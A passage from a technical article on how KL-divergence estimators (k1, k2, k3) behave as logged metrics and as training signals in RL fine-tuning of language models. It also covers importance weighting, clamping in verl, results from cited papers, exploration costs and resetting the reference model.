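| Same weights in an inference engine with a small discrepancy | 0.79 | 0.179 | 0.198 |

Several updates on one batch and stale rollouts cause the same error to different degrees. With samples from π_old, k1 averages KL(π_old‖π_ref) − KL(π_old‖π). The second term is zero before the first update and grows as the policy moves away from π_old. When π_old is the reference, the first term is zero, so the average is negative however far the policy has moved. A negative k1 on a large batch can therefore be a sign of old samples rather than noise. k1 can also be too high if the policy has been returning towards the reference, as in the fourth row. In this example, k3 errs in the opposite direction from k1.

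Temperature divides the model's scores before the softmax, so a value below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, drops the rest and rescales the probabilities it kept. In the table, both settings oversample the token that training made more likely, so k1 is too high. They can also hide drift. In example B, the true KL is 0.882, but top-p sampling at 0.8 removes the new token, so k1 is −0.222 and k3 is 0.027.

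Scoring with the truncated and rescaled probabilities would make the formulas consistent again, but they would then give the KL of the sampling distribution from the reference, rather than the KL of the model's full distribution. The sampling distribution's KL is reasonable to track if people will use the model with those sampling settings.

A subtler mismatch arises because most large training systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that the two programs can give the same text different probabilities, even with identical weights, because they differ in numerical precision, decoding or serving software. This makes every sample slightly off-policy.

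If the training engine scores both models, the mismatch can move the estimate up or down. The inference engine in the table gives the first token a probability of 0.79, which lowers k1 to 0.179, while a probability of 0.81 would raise it to 0.207. If the code instead takes the policy's log-probabilities from the inference engine and the reference's from the training engine, the estimate also includes the disagreement between the engines. Suppose the policy and the reference are identical, but one engine gives a token a probability of 0.80 and the other gives it 0.79. The k1 average is then 0.0003 nats when it should be zero. If this happens at all 500 positions of a response, it adds up to 0.15 nats of apparent drift before the first update.

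The remedies that Liang and colleagues review include correcting the sample weights, filtering out extreme cases, lowering the learning rate and matching the precision of the two engines. Their own experiments generated text at 8-bit precision to enlarge the mismatch. They studied whether updates improve the model that people will use, and didn't measure errors in the KL estimate.

### Importance weighting and its cost

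Importance weighting corrects for the wrong source of samples by giving each one the weight

w = π(y) / π_sampler(y).

A response counts double if the current policy is twice as likely to produce it as the sampler was. Amini and colleagues correct k1 this way for samples from an older policy, averaging w · log(π/π_ref), where w is the weight. In the stale rollout with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and the weighted average is 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193, which equals the true KL.

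Weights can't correct for a token that the sampler never draws. With top-p at 0.8, the remaining token has a weight of 0.8, and the weighted k1 is 0.376. This estimate omits the second token's negative contribution, and drawing more samples won't fix that.

For a whole response, w is the product of all the token weights, and its variance grows quickly with length. Suppose the log-weight at each token is an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the two policies' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 5 per cent. Over 500 tokens, the log-weight has a variance of 1.25. The effective sample size, a common measure of the resulting loss of precision, is the number of responses divided by one plus the variance of w. For 1,000 responses, it is about 290 at 500 tokens and about 7 at 2,000 tokens.

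Weighting each token only by its own ratio avoids the long product. This corrects the probability of choosing the token but not the probability of reaching its context, so the estimate stays biased towards contexts the old policy favoured. An exact correction at position t needs the product of the ratios up to and including t.

Another compromise is to cap the weights. PyTorch has an optional maximum for the ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the data. In verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, the example settings in *Config Explanation* use token weights, capped at 2.0, to correct the mismatch between generation and training. A cap limits the noise but adds bias. If the new token in example B had a probability of 0.05 when the sampler drew it and has 0.2 now, its proper weight is 4. Capping it at 2 gives a k1 average of 0.35,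 which is closer to the true 0.88 than the unweighted 0.05 but still far below it.

Turning on such a correction doesn't necessarily correct the logged KL. The Chinese-language tutorial *PPO GRPO GSPO DAPO的Loss计算与代码实现* reproduces verl code that passes the weights to the policy-loss function but masks, averages and logs the KL values separately.

### What a clamp at 10 removes

The TorchRL function returns one k3 value per token and leaves masking and averaging to the caller. A mask marks which positions belong to the response. If the code pads the 500-token response above to 1,024 positions, with zeros in the added positions, and the caller averages without the mask, the mean falls from 0.03 to about 0.015.

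verl does more of the work itself. According to verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a page on its settings, the default aggregation is the mean over tokens and the default KL loss type is `low_var_kl`, the library's name for k3. The KL loss is off by default, and the *Config Explanation* says to turn it on for GRPO.

In the 0.5 series of verl, the k3 code first limits log r to the range from −20 to 20 so that the exponential can't overflow, then caps the k3 value at 10. The code has no such limits for k1 or k2. A comment credits the function to TRL, another widely used library, but TRL may not apply the same limits today.

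The cap at 10 is much tighter than the limit on log r. It takes effect once a token is about 13.6 times less likely under the policy than under the reference, or about 60,000 times more likely. The cap therefore mainly affects rare tokens that the policy is making less likely.

In example A, the cap lowers the fourth token's reading from 45 to 10. The variance of k3 falls from 2.51 to 0.61, still higher than k1's 0.40, and its mean falls from 0.380 to 0.345, an error of 9 per cent. That error might be acceptable in exchange for less noise, but the cap can also get the direction of change wrong. When the fourth token's probability shrinks from 0.001 to 0.0001, the true KL rises from 0.380 to 0.385, while the capped k3 falls from 0.345 to 0.337. The plot then shows the policy returning slightly towards the reference while it is still moving away.

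## What happens when the estimate is used as a training signal

When the KL estimate is used in training, the gradient it produces matters more than its accuracy. The gradient is the rate at which a quantity changes with each of the model's parameters, and it determines which way the optimiser moves them. An estimator can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient, as k3 does in the loss, while k2 gives the right gradient there even though its average is wrong.

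### Why the right average can have the wrong gradient

The policy appears twice in KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), once as the weight on each outcome and once inside the logarithm. A change in the parameters therefore changes both how often the policy produces y and the reading that y gets. For any formula k(y) whose average is the KL, the product rule gives

∇KL = E[ ∇k(y) ] + E[ k(y) · ∇log π(y) ],

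where ∇ stands for the gradient and ∇log π(y) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more likely. The first term covers the change in the readings, and the second covers the change in how often each y turns up.

Training code usually computes only one of the gradient's two terms. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so using the KL estimate as a loss gives only the first term. A reinforcement learning update multiplies each response's reward by ∇log π(y), so including the estimate in the reward gives only the second. Tang and Munos identified the term that is missing when the estimate is used as a loss, and Shah and colleagues analyzed both placements.

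The derivations below also use the fact that ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own samples, because Σ π · ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇(Σ π) = ∇1 = 0. So if an update pushes every sampled token up by the same amount, the pushes cancel on average.

### What each set-up does on average

When k1 = log π(y) − log π_ref(y) is used as a loss, the reference term drops out of the gradient because the reference model is frozen, which leaves only ∇log π(y). This gradient averages to zero over samples from the policy, so no value of β can keep the policy near the reference.

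With k1 in reward, the missing first term is the one that has just turned out to be zero, so the second term is the complete gradient:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ −log r · ∇log π(y) ].

With k2 as the loss, the chain rule gives ∇ ½(log r)² = −log r · ∇log π(y), which is the same expression for every sample. Liu and colleagues prove the equivalence for on-policy training, treating a whole response as one action. The equivalence holds only if k2 is used in the loss alone. Adding it to the reward as well would give the correct gradient of k2's average, which is not the KL.

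With k3 as loss, the derivative is (1 − r) · ∇log π(y). The 1 averages out, and what remains is

−Σ π · (π_ref/π) · ∇log π = −Σ π_ref · ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

This is the gradient of the forward KL, although k3's value estimates the reverse KL. The gradient comes entirely from r − 1, the term Schulman added to cancel noise. Tang and Munos therefore call the regularising effect incidental, and note that the general formula −log r + λ(r − 1) gives λ times the forward-KL gradient. The λ that gave the least noisy estimate was 0.24 in example A and 4.4 in example B. Tuning λ to reduce noise would therefore also change the strength of the penalty, by a factor of 18 between those two examples.

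With k3 in reward, the code gets the full reverse-KL gradient minus the first term, which is

∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

When the policy is close to the reference model, the two gradients nearly cancel, leaving almost no penalty. Their sum can point in the wrong direction when the policy is further away.

In the two-token example from the previous section, the reference gives each token a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The gradient here is with respect to the first token's logit, the score that the softmax turns into its probability. A positive gradient means that the penalty lowers this score, moving the policy back towards 0.5.

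| Set-up | When the policy draws the first token | When it draws the second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 as loss | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
| k1 in reward | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| k2 as loss | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| k3 as loss | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 |
| k3 in reward | 0.019 | −0.467 | −0.078 |

The true gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.222, but with k3 in the reward the average gradient is negative, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. For the second token, which the policy underuses, k1 is −0.916. Subtracting this from the reward gives a bonus that encourages the policy to use the token more, which pulls it back toward the reference. k3 was designed to remove negative values, so it can't provide this bonus. It is 0.584 for the second token and only 0.095 for the first, so the policy loses more reward for the token it already underuses.

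In example A, the k3 estimate for the fourth token is 45. At β = 0.05, that subtracts 2.25 from the reward, more than a correct answer usually earns. In example B, by contrast, using k3 in the reward still pulls the policy back, because the token with the large estimate is the one the policy has started to overuse.

### Levelling off and exploding

k2 and k3 as loss both multiply ∇log π(y) by a number, −log r for k2 and 1 − r for k3. A positive multiplier makes the sampled token less likely, and a negative one makes it more likely.

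| Token | r | −log r | 1 − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A, likeliest | 0.556 | 0.588 | 0.444 |
| Example A, rarest | 50 | −3.9 | −49 |
| Example B, usual | 1.249 | −0.222 | −0.249 |
| Example B, new | 0.005 | 5.3 | 0.995 |

Liu and colleagues describe 1 − r as a first-order approximation to −log r. Near r = 1, the two differ by about ½(r − 1)². As r approaches 0, −log r keeps growing but 1 − r levels off at 1, so k3 as loss pushes about equally hard against a token that has become a hundred times as likely and one that has become a million times as likely. As r grows large, 1 − r becomes negative much faster than −log r does.

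Averaged over many draws, the explosion helps restore tokens that the policy has abandoned. For a softmax, the average forward-KL gradient on a token's score is π − π_ref, and the reverse-KL gradient is π · (−log r − KL). For the fourth token in example A, these are −0.049 and −0.0043. The forward KL pulls this token back eleven times as hard because its gradient doesn't approach zero as the token's probability does. The reverse KL was similarly insensitive when the three-word policy dropped "long", which added almost nothing to the KL.

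However, k3 as loss applies that pull only about once in a thousand draws, in a single update with a multiplier of −49. If the policy's probability for the token falls to 0.0001, the update comes once in ten thousand draws, with a multiplier of −499. A token that never appears in the samples gets almost none of this pull. Training code also tends to suppress such outliers. For example, verl has a hard cap of 10 on the k3 value. The slope above a hard cap is zero, so if the optimiser differentiates through it, the fourth token's sample contributes no gradient. This reduces the average pull on that token from −0.049 to about −0.00005, which removes the part of the forward KL that the reverse KL lacks.

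If stability matters most, Liu and colleagues suggest an alternative derived from the squared difference between the two models' probabilities. Its multiplier, π − π_ref, stays between −1 and 1. For example A's most likely and rarest tokens, the multiplier is 0.4 and −0.049, so it is stable but has very little effect on rare tokens.

The difference also changes where training ends up. For a single choice among responses, Tang and Munos show that the best policy under a forward-KL penalty is no longer proportional to π_ref · exp(R/β) but equal to

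β · π_ref / (c − R),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Take the earlier pair of equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 1 the forward KL favours the better one by 2.4 to 1, close to the reverse KL's 2.7 to 1. At β = 0.1 it allows only 20 to 1 instead of about 22,000 to 1, which leaves the unrewarded response nearly 5 per cent of the probability. The same β can therefore mean a far stronger penalty under one divergence than under the other, and which is stronger depends on how the policy has drifted. In example A the forward-KL gradient on the first token's score is about twice the reverse-KL gradient (0.40 against 0.19). In example B, on the new token's score, it is less than a quarter of it (0.20 against 0.88).

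### The effect on later tokens

Suppose the first token of a response determines which of two methods is used to solve a problem, and the policy and the reference model both give each method a probability of 0.5. With the first method, the policy continues exactly as the reference would. With the second, the KL divergence over the later tokens totals 10 nats. The KL over whole responses is therefore 5 nats, and the policy could reduce it either by changing those later tokens or by using the second method less often.

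A per-token loss works only on the later tokens. At the opening token r = 1, so both −log r and 1 − r are zero. The full gradient on the second choice's score is 0.5 · 0.5 · 10 = 2.5. To include it, Tang and Munos multiply each token's direction by the sum of all the log-ratios from that token onwards:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ Σₜ ( Σₛ≥ₜ −log rₛ ) · ∇log π(yₜ | context at t) ].

They call this the cumulative estimate. It leaves out the log-ratios of earlier tokens because they are already fixed when the policy draws token t, so they multiply the gradient of that token's log-probability, which averages zero. Putting k1 in the reward and crediting the total to every token gives the same gradient on average, but with more noise.

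Using k1 in the reward is therefore equivalent to using k2 as a loss when the code squares the log-ratio of the whole response, but the more common per-token k2 keeps only the s = t terms. The equivalence also helps explain how whole-response k2 could train the diffusion model stably in the previous section, even though it's useless for measuring the KL divergence.

Per-token k3 gives a forward-KL gradient at each position, but in contexts sampled from the policy, whereas the forward KL over whole responses requires contexts sampled from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the result isn't even a partial gradient of any established divergence between the two models' responses. Shah and colleagues add that updates that don't follow the gradient of any objective aren't guaranteed to be stable near an optimum.

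### What happened in language models

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on their 100-armed toy problem. They started from a policy that differed from the reference and minimised only the KL. Using k1 as the loss increased the KL because its random updates moved the policy without consistently returning it towards the reference. Using k3 as the loss reduced the KL, but more slowly than the correct gradient did.

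They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward for matching the reference answer. They plotted reward against KL(π‖π_ref), so a better method would reach the same reward at a lower KL. Using k1 as the loss did worst at every β, as expected, because it is equivalent to having no penalty. Using k3 as the loss gave a curve similar to that of the correct per-token gradient. The researchers suspect this is because the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL were nearly equal.

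The second experiment started much further from the reference model. An 8B model learned to imitate a 70B one by minimising KL(π‖π_ref) on its own responses, with no other reward. The correct per-token gradient reduced the KL steadily, while k3 as loss made little progress. The whole-response gradient did better still, and both ways of reducing its noise (the cumulative sum, and subtracting the average log-ratio of the other responses in the batch) sped it up further. This is clear evidence that k3 as loss doesn't minimise the reverse KL. It is weaker evidence about which model would be more useful, because the experiment judged k3 by a divergence that its gradient doesn't target.

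Shah and colleagues ran the largest comparison with a task reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on-policy on 7,500 MATH problems, sampling five responses per problem, each up to 1,024 tokens long. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

k3 in reward collapsed partly or completely at every β, meaning here that accuracy broke down. k1 as loss was erratic. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. For Qwen, the March 2026 version of the paper contradicts itself: the text says that β = 0.3 and 1 were unstable and that 0.1 behaved like a run without a penalty, but the caption under the plot names 0.1 and 1. Either way, instability appeared at the largest β, where the zero-average noise is strongest. When the researchers made four updates per batch instead of one, Qwen collapsed at every β with k1 as loss. k1 in reward stayed stable with four updates.

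The two remaining configurations, k1 in reward and k3 as loss, were both stable on-policy. They were tested on two mathematics sets (in domain) and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions (out of domain). For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in reward beat k3 as loss by 6.21 per cent in domain and 19.06 per cent out of domain. For Llama, the gain was larger in domain (15.94 per cent) than out of domain (3.65 per cent). These are relative gains, so 6.21 per cent would raise a score of 50 to about 53.

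The difference in accuracy is consistent in direction, but its cause is less clear. Accuracy fell as β rose in both set-ups, and the same β need not constrain a model equally in each, so k3 as loss may have been less accurate partly because it constrained these models more. In checkpoints of the Qwen runs, the forward KL stayed lower with k3 as loss and the policy's entropy stayed lower with k1 in reward, as the derivations predict. The researchers say that neither finding directly explains the difference in accuracy.

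A further test comes closer to isolating the effect of the gradient. Any unbiased estimator supplies both terms of the product rule when it is used in both the reward and the loss. At β = 0.1, after 150 steps on Qwen, k1 in both places, k3 in both places and k1 in reward all outperformed k3 as loss, and k3 in both places scored highest out of domain. The weaker result for k3 as loss therefore came from the missing term rather than the formula for k3.

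The researchers repeated the four original set-ups asynchronously, with text generation lagging well behind the model updates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number, with β = 0.005. Samples this stale make all four gradients biased, but the set-ups ranked in the same order as before. Training was unstable with k1 as loss, with k3 in reward, and with no KL penalty. It was stable with k1 in reward and with k3 as loss, and k1 in reward again produced the better final Qwen model.

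### When the correct gradient scored worse

Liu and colleagues compared k1, k2 and k3 as loss on two mathematical Qwen models, on-policy and always at β = 0.5. These are their average benchmark scores:

| | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general | 7B, maths | 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No KL penalty | 31.3 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 as loss | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
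| k2 as loss | 24.0 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 as loss | 24.1 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

k1 as loss again did about as well as no penalty, although the 7B policy drifted abruptly late in the run. k2 held the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, with less variable rewards, but k3 scored slightly higher in every column. This fits the levelling-off of 1 − r, which gives the policy more room to favour new tokens. At β = 0.5 both penalties had cancelled much of the benefit of training, so the looser one had an advantage. With a single β, the experiment can't show whether k2 at a lower setting would have caught up.

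Another result conflicts with the advice to put k1 in the reward. *KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a 7B teacher as the reference for a 1.5B student, so the KL penalty also trained the student to imitate the teacher. Training collapsed early when the KL was part of GRPO's reward. It was stable when k2 was the loss, and the student finished ahead of both plain GRPO and plain imitation of the teacher. Using k3 as the loss gave similar training rewards and 1.4 per cent lower accuracy on AIME24, but that set of competition problems is so small that a gap of this size is weak evidence.

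GRPO's way of scaling rewards may explain the collapse. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the responses to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, their rewards differ only in the KL term. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels β, so the penalty has the full weight of an ordinary reward signal in those groups, even at the β of 0.002 that Xu and colleagues used. Shah and colleagues used algorithms that subtract a baseline but don't divide by the group's standard deviation, which could be why k1 in reward worked for them. The runs also differed in response length (the student's context was 20,000 tokens) and in the distance between the two models, so this remains a conjecture. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping the KL term out of the normalisation when it is separate from the reward, because rescaling it changes the effective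 β.

### Bug or regulariser

Tang and Munos describe the use of k3 as a loss as a bug. They contrast their view with that of Yifan Zhang and colleagues, who noticed the same forward-KL gradient at about the same time and treated it as one possible design. The case for calling it a bug is strong when someone says they are penalising KL(π‖π_ref) with weight β, because k3 as a loss does something else and has a different optimum. The distillation runs show that the two can differ widely.

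The best evidence that the forward KL is nevertheless a good regulariser comes from Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine and averaged its accuracy over seven datasets. Their reference was a slowly moving average of the policy's parameters instead of a frozen model. With that reference and k3 as the loss, accuracy was 34.8 per cent. They then calculated the KL exactly over the 32 most likely tokens at each position and estimated the remainder from one extra sample, which raised accuracy to 36.4 per cent with the reverse KL and 42.3 per cent with the forward KL. The forward KL also kept the policy's entropy higher for most of training. When they added a term to the reverse KL that moves probability from the most likely tokens to the others, its accuracy rose to 42.5 per cent, about the same as with the forward KL.

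The forward KL worked well, and k3 as loss did 7.5 points worse. The two have the same gradient on average, so the direction of the divergence can't explain the gap, but noise can. A calculation over the reference's 32 most likely tokens raises the probability of a token the policy has nearly stopped using at every position where the reference would have used it, whereas k3 does so only when the token is sampled, perhaps once in a thousand draws. The result may not fully carry over to a frozen reference, because a moving reference lets the policy drift any distance as long as it drifts slowly.

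Zhang and Ba also dispute that the whole-response gradient is the right one to use. It penalises each token for all the divergence that follows, and they argue that this doesn't help in long reasoning, where the task reward is reliable. They cite WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response KL in the reward and the same kind of moving reference. It reached 10.6 per cent on their search tasks, against 31.2 per cent for ordinary GRPO. WARP was developed separately, so the gap may have other causes. The argument about length is still plausible, because the noise in the summed log-ratios grows with the number of tokens, and Shah and colleagues got their on-policy gains with responses of at most 1,024 tokens.

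k3 as loss is best regarded as a noisy forward-KL penalty. Someone who wants the reverse KL should choose another set-up, and someone who wants the forward KL can get a better estimate of it from more than the sampled token. To keep k3 and still get a per-token reverse-KL gradient, Zhang and Ba multiply it by the policy's probability divided by a frozen copy of the same number. The ratio equals 1, so the reading doesn't change, but its derivative supplies the missing second term.

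The table shows the average effect of each set-up on-policy. With samples from an older policy, every version needs importance weights. PPO applies them automatically to anything in the reward, but Liu and colleagues found that implementations using KL as a loss usually leave them out.

| Set-up | Average gradient | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| k1 as loss | Zero | Nothing; it only adds noise |
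| k1 in reward | KL(π‖π_ref) over whole responses | The stated objective, if reward scaling doesn't distort β |
| k2 as loss, per token | KL(π‖π_ref) at each position, without the effect on later tokens | A firm hold on newly favoured tokens and a weak one on abandoned tokens |
| k2 as loss, whole response | KL(π‖π_ref) over whole responses | The stated objective, with noise that grows with length |
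| k3 as loss, per token | KL(π_ref‖π) at each position, in contexts the policy wrote | A loose hold on newly favoured tokens, and rare, very large pushes towards abandoned ones |
| k3 in reward | KL(π‖π_ref) over whole responses minus the per-token KL(π_ref‖π) | Almost nothing near the reference; further away it can increase drift |
| k3 in both reward and loss | KL(π‖π_ref) over whole responses | The stated objective |

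## How the penalty can suppress useful exploration

Exploration means trying responses that are unlikely under the current policy. It is useful when it raises the probability of a response that is also unlikely under the reference but earns a high reward. In example B, one new token produced a KL of 0.88 nats, and the penalty is the same size whether that token helps or harms.

### The cost of a rare but correct response

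Suppose one response to a prompt is correct and earns a reward of 1, and all the others earn 0. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the reverse-KL penalty multiplies the odds of the correct response by about 22,000. If the reference produces that response one time in ten, the best policy produces it more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but if the reference produces it once in a million, the best policy produces it only about 2 per cent of the time.

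Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the probability of the rare response from 2 per cent to 99.8 per cent. The change is abrupt because a policy that always gives the rare response has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference model, and the penalty, β times that divergence, is smaller than the reward of 1 once β falls below 0.072.

The forward KL is far more permissive here. Under the optimum Tang and Munos derived for it, the same one-in-a-million response gets about 90 per cent of the probability at β = 0.1. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) proposes the forward KL for this reason, and argues that the reverse KL limits a model's improvement by confining it to reasoning paths within the reference's support. This confinement is only partial, because a softmax gives every response some probability, and it loosens as β shrinks. Even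 without the penalty, training may not find a rare response, since with 16 samples per prompt, a one-in-a-million response appears about once in 60,000 visits to that prompt.

### Three causes of an excessive penalty

A penalty can hold the policy back too much if the KL estimate is too high, if rare spikes in the estimate push the policy back towards the reference, or if the estimate is correct but β is too large.

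Overestimating the KL divergence does harm when the estimate is used in the reward or to set β. In example B, k2 averages 2.83 nats, while the true value is 0.88. With k2 in the reward at β = 0.05, one use of the new token lowers a response's reward by 0.70, compared with 0.26 for k1. A controller that targets 0.88 nats but measures it with k2 would hold the new token's probability at about 9 per cent instead of 20. When k2 is used as a loss, the overestimate is harmless because the gradient is correct.

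Rare spikes occur because k3 becomes very large on tokens that the policy has made very unlikely. For the rarest token in example A, k3 as loss has a multiplier of −49. At β = 0.05, the penalty therefore pushes that token up about 2.5 times as hard as a reward one unit below average pushes it down. If the policy had made the token unlikely because it leads to wrong answers, the update undoes some of that learning. At β = 0.001, the penalty pushes only a twentieth as hard as the reward, so a spike of this size has little effect.

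*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares two strengths, β, of a KL penalty towards the starting model in GRPO training. At β = 0.001 the model kept the accuracy of GRPO without a penalty, but at β = 0.1 it lost more than five percentage points. *ARMOR* (2026) describes β = 1 as suppressing both harmful drift and useful exploration.

| Cause | KL readings | Other signs in the logs |
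|---|---|---|
| The estimate is too high | k2 stays well above k1 on the same tokens, or the KL is above zero before the first update | A controller keeps raising β although k1 is flat |
| Rare spikes | k3 and its largest per-token value jump while k1 barely moves | The size of the gradient jumps at the same step, and reward may dip afterwards |
| β is too large | k1, k2 and k3 agree and stay low | Reward levels off early, without spikes, and goes higher in a rerun with a smaller β |

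The rerun is necessary in the last case because KL also stays low and steady, and reward flat, when a model has learned all it can. Lowering β also shrinks any spikes, so the rerun identifies the cause only if the original logs had no spikes, and code that caps k3 can hide spikes from those logs.

### A few tokens that decide the answer

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied a task in which success depends on a few tokens. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to N digits by writing out every step. They then used reinforcement learning on numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise. The model typically failed by treating a longer number as if it had a familiar length, for example by closing a list of digits too early. The researchers call the tokens where this error can occur critical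 tokens. A mistake on any of them always led to a wrong sum.

The pretrained model's predictions were also less certain at these tokens. The researchers measured certainty as 1 − H/H_max, where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution and H_max is its maximum. For a model pretrained on up to seven digits, certainty at the critical tokens was 0.13 lower than elsewhere.

One remedy multiplies each token's KL penalty by the reference model's certainty raised to a power, which was 150 in the main experiment. A certainty of 0.999 leaves 86 per cent of the penalty, and a certainty of 0.87 leaves less than a billionth of it. The policy is therefore almost free to change the critical tokens, where the reference model is less certain, while the penalty still keeps the rest of the response close to the reference.

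The researchers tested the reweighted penalty on eight-digit numbers, using the model pretrained on seven-digit numbers. It gave higher accuracy than the standard penalty, and the probability of the right choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high. With the standard penalty, that probability often fell back to its starting level. The researchers show the gain only as curves. They call it significant in the main text, but in the appendix, which averages nine random seeds, they describe a slight advantage with wide error margins for exponents from 10 to 500. At an exponent of 10,000, performance dropped sharply. That exponent removes more than 99.99 per cent of the penalty even at tokens where the model's certainty is 0.999, so the penalty was probably useful on tokens that weren't critical.

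The estimator doesn't explain the problem, because the researchers used k2 in the loss, which has the correct per-token gradient. The coefficient, which was 5, might explain it. If it acts like β in the formula for the best policy, the standard penalty lets the odds of a correct choice grow by a factor of only about 1.2. The researchers varied the exponent but reported no run with a smaller coefficient, so the experiment doesn't show that reweighting beats a weaker uniform penalty. Reweighting also doesn't help where the pretrained model is confidently wrong, as the researchers acknowledge.

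### Limits on each update

Even without a reference penalty, PPO and GRPO limit changes to unlikely tokens because they restrict the policy to a trust region around the snapshot π_old. For each sampled token, the code divides the new probability by the old one. Once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, the code blocks any update that would push it further out. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that a token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. It raised the upper limit of the range to 1.28.

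In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026), Qi, Zhou and colleagues object to limiting the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the allowed range, but shifts only about 0.1 per cent of the total probability. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 shifts 19 per cent, yet the ratio of 0.81 is within the range. Their method, DPPO, instead limits the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. A version that also tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

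One experiment tested how much clipping slows learning by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems without the upper and lower clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The reward rose substantially faster, and removing both limits worked better than removing either one alone. Removing only the upper limit, which gives unlikely tokens more room to rise in probability, kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but entropy then collapsed and the reward fell.

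These experiments concern drift from the snapshot, so the argument applies only partly to a penalty for drift from the reference. Clipping depends on each token's probability ratio, whereas KL is an average over possible tokens. If the same two changes happened relative to the reference, with all other tokens grouped together, the exact KL would be 0.0036 nats for the first and 0.43 nats for the second, which correctly ranks the second as larger. A single-sample k1 estimate reverses that ranking if the policy draws the raised token in the first case, giving 4.6, and the lowered token in the second, giving −0.21.

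Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, a follow-up from June 2026, keep the limit on absolute change but replace the way DPPO enforces it. DPPO discards a token's gradient beyond the limit, so nothing moves the token back. When an update moves away from the snapshot, the new method, DRPO, multiplies the gradient by

1 − |π − π_old| / δ,

where δ is the limit. The factor shrinks to zero as the change approaches δ and becomes negative beyond it, which pulls the token back. Yao and colleagues also show that if a k1 or k3 penalty towards the snapshot balances the reward at all, it does so at a fixed quotient. Such a penalty therefore has the same bias against unlikely tokens as clipping.

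DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods in all six of the paper's main settings, and it also beat a plain KL penalty. However, the paper's explanation doesn't fit its stated δ of 12.5. A probability can't change by more than 1, so with that value the factor would never drop below 0.92 and the pull back would never happen. If 12.5 is the reciprocal of the limit, then δ is 0.08 and the explanation works, but the paper doesn't say so.

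### Dropping the penalty

*DAPO* also removes the reference penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, so keeping it close is unnecessary. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long responses, also drops the penalty. In *DAPO*, a program checks the final answer, so the policy has no reward model to exploit. Removing the penalty also avoids storing a reference model and scoring every token with it.

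The exploration benefit of removing the KL penalty is harder to establish. *DAPO* removed the penalty and raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 30 to 50. But the paper attributes the increase to five other changes, which the team added one at a time, and doesn't measure the effect of removing the penalty.

Outputs can lose variety even when the penalty is weak. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests small policies that choose each token based only on the previous one and are rewarded for valid outputs. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.02, averaged over eight random base models, 99.6 per cent of outputs were valid, but entropy had fallen to 0.23.

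### Resetting the reference

Another option is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses this method, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it as ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to the survey, training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL comes to dominate the objective.

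Suppose a run reaches the best policy for its β, resets the reference to that policy and trains again on the same task. The formula for the best policy then multiplies each response's probability by exp(R/β) a second time, before normalisation, so the result is the same as a single run with half the β. After n rounds, it is the same as a single run with β/n. The one-in-a-million response at β = 0.1 therefore goes from about 2 per cent after the first round to 99.8 per cent after the second.

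Resetting the reference model lets engineers check the model between rounds, which a small β from the start does not. But resets also let responses that exploit a flaw in the reward gain probability, just as useful responses do. Nothing limits the model's total distance from the original, and the KL reading no longer shows that distance.

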